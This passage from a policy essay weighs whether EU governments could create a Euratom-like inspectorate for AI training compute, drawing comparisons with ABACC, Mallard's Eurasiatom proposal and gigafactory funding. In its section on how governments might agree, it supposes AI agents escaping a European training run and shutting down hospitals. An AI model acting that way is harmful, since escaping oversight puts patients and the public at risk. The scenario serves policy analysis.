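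Seven gigafactories would receive about €4.3 billion each on average. If no country hosted more than one, 20 member states would have none. Countries with a gigafactory could accept inspections as a condition of the funding, and the others could approve the spending in return for a guaranteed share of the computing time.

No government appears to have proposed this link, although there will soon be an opportunity to do so. António Costa, the president of the European Council, considers the next budget decisive for European AI, and the leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

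In 1957 France wanted Euratom badly enough to accept the Common Market. Today no large member state seems willing to make concessions on other matters to get a European compute inspectorate. Hungary and the twenty states that called for an institution to enable verification have asked for international arrangements, which would also bind their competitors.

### Direct powers are no longer new

European companies are much more used to common authorities than they were in 1957, because the Commission now inspects cartels, nuclear plants and some AI systems. In Germany and Spain, which have no national safeguards authority, nuclear operators deal directly with the Commission. Sweden and Finland kept their national authorities when they joined Euratom. Södersten attributes such differences to tradition, timing and geopolitics, and warns that they may create unequal conditions for operators in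 different countries.

Governments negotiating an AI treaty would face the same choice. A country with a capable AI authority might insist on keeping it, while a smaller country might be glad to leave the work to the Commission. Experience also makes governments more careful. The six founders could only guess how the Commission would use its powers, but Germany has since seen it send a board of outsiders into a German company.

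| Condition | At the end of 2026 | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier that wants controls | Half present | The United States requires licences for large training runs and expects the same of countries that buy its chips |
| Fear of one member's programme | Absent | One member state trains a powerful military model in secret |
| Fear of scarcity | Present, but it favours speed | Chip suppliers or public funders make inspection a condition |
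| Few owners to resist | Half present: few developers, but powerful ones | Leading developers support a binding inspectorate |
| A larger bargain | Available but unused | Governments tie gigafactory funding to inspection |
| Familiarity with direct powers | Present | Companies or national courts successfully resist the AI Office's first inspections |

### What Argentina and Brazil left out

According to Marzo (2025), the only two regional systems of nuclear safeguards are Euratom and the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentina and Brazil agreed in July 1991 to create ABACC. Each had been suspicious of the other's nuclear programme, and since 1985 their presidents had made joint declarations to build trust. The two countries could also strike a larger bargain, because in March 1991 they had founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay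 and Uruguay.

ABACC checks installations and accounts much as Euratom does. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) counts 75 installations in Argentina and Brazil and more than 3,200 inspections in three decades. The IAEA also verifies ABACC's findings under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994.

Argentina and Brazil did not give ABACC Euratom's direct authority over companies. If ABACC's inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the agency's commission informs the country concerned, and a country that has broken the agreement must put matters right. Both countries kept their national authorities, and Marzo and colleagues say that ABACC should not be mistaken for a binational authority. The two governments also did not adopt common ownership of nuclear material or create an agency with exclusive rights over supply.

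The account comes from ABACC's own staff, who naturally present the agency as a success. Still, it has lasted through many changes of government, and it handles three times as much uranium and five times as much plutonium as at the start, with no more officers. It also updates its rules sensibly. Only a treaty amendment can change the basic principles, which are in an annex, but the agency's commission can revise the detailed procedures. A compute treaty could put its training thresholds in procedures that can be revised the same way.

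ABACC depends on Brazil and Argentina each wanting to know what the other is doing. The United States and China have the same motive, but France and Germany hardly do. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore look more like ABACC than Euratom, and would probably leave each government to punish its own companies.

### Mallard's plan for the Mediterranean

Grégoire Mallard, a sociologist who has studied Euratom's history, wanted to copy more of the treaty. Mallard (2016), in *Can the Euratom Treaty Inspire the Middle East?*, proposed a body called "Eurasiatom" for the countries of the southern Mediterranean. It would have had three parts:

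- a control agency to safeguard nuclear material together with the IAEA;
- a planning commission to pool research that has both civil and military uses;
- a supply agency to buy nuclear fuel from abroad.

The parts of Euratom were meant to support each other. If countries did sensitive research together, no government would start a programme just because its neighbour had one. A secure fuel supply would give governments less reason to build enrichment plants.

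Mallard named two main obstacles. Undemocratic governments would have to accept democratic rules in the regional body. The exporters, including France, the United States and Russia, would have to deal with that body rather than make separate agreements with its members. Europe could face the second problem with AI chips. A government that could get chips directly from Washington on good terms would have little reason to accept stricter European conditions.

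In another presentation, *Preventing Nuclear Proliferation and Bringing in Outliers*, Mallard added a regional court but left open whether the body needed a parliament. Neither presentation proposes sanctions on companies or an equivalent of Euratom's administrator. In *The Middle East at a crossroads*, Mallard and Foradori (2013) argued that a Euratom-like organisation could help prevent crises in the region, although disarmament would take more.

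No Middle Eastern government has joined such a body. *Prospects for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Middle East* (2026) finds that states still face obstacles to agreeing on who would verify a nuclear-weapon-free zone and how to enforce it. ABACC has not spread either, though its Argentine secretary recommended it in 2010 for the Middle East, the two Koreas, and India and Pakistan (Valente, *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World*, 2010).

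In nearly seventy years, governments have created one similar regional inspectorate, for Argentina and Brazil, and they did not give it Euratom's unusual powers over companies. Part of the reason may be that the two countries had no equivalent of the Commission and the Court of Justice. The EU has these institutions, so it would not face this obstacle in giving an AI inspectorate stronger powers.

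### How governments might come to agree

A serious incident in Europe could change governments' priorities quickly. If agents escaped from a training run in a European data centre and shut down several hospitals, voters would ask why nobody had inspected the site, and governments could no longer treat AI safety as mainly an American problem. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI only two months after the Hugging Face attack, which was much less harmful than this would be.

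But the leaders who met in Dublin two months after her speech took no decisions. The Suez crisis helped governments finish a treaty they were already negotiating, and an AI incident would have more effect if a draft treaty already existed. Without a draft, governments would probably use existing laws, and public attention might fade before they agreed on a treaty.

A deal between the United States and China could create a different demand for European inspectors. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. If they later agreed to limit training, neither would readily admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. Europe could offer inspectors with long experience of checking private companies, and it has few frontier developers of its own to favour.

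China might not consider European AI inspectors neutral. Mallard recalls that the Communist bloc attacked Euratom, while India and Pakistan complained of a double standard. Other countries accepted Euratom's inspections more readily after the 1973 agreement gave the IAEA a role in verifying them. A European AI inspectorate would probably need a similar outside check before China trusted it.

The EU could also offer companies access to its market in exchange for inspection. Suppose a developer earns €4 billion a year in the EU, and inspections delay each year's new model there by one month. Even if the developer lost all its EU revenue for that month, the delay would cost it about €330 million, far less than leaving the market. The exchange would appeal to such a company, provided its own government allowed it to admit the inspectors. The exchange would not cover models that the company kept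 out of the EU.

### Why they would more likely refuse

Governments could get much of what they want from AI without a treaty. They want data centres, chips and companies of their own, and in Dublin they discussed how to pay for them. Costa raised safety there, but he named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to discuss it. While other countries hesitate, a government can support a worldwide agreement in those forums without giving up much. Strict controls in Europe alone would impose costs at once and would not apply to most frontier training.

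The United States, on which Europe depends for chips, might also oppose the treaty. The first governments to sign would risk slower chip deliveries, while those that stayed out would keep their supply. In 1957 American pressure and the desire for nuclear energy both favoured a common inspectorate, but American pressure and the desire for AI now make European governments less willing to restrict AI companies.

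For these reasons, a treaty with the full range of Euratom's powers is more likely to be refused than accepted. This would be most likely to change if the United States regulated large training runs itself. European controls would then cost companies less, and the United States would have a reason to want them. An incident in Europe could also change the outcome, but only if governments blamed it on a lack of inspection. If they blamed it on dependence on foreign AI, they might spend more on their own models and postpone inspections again.

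A narrower agreement to register chips and inspect publicly funded data centres has better prospects, because it could satisfy American concerns about smuggling and help settle the dispute over gigafactories. Its prospects would worsen if the budget talks ended without conditions on the money, or if the United States again offered some member states better terms than others.
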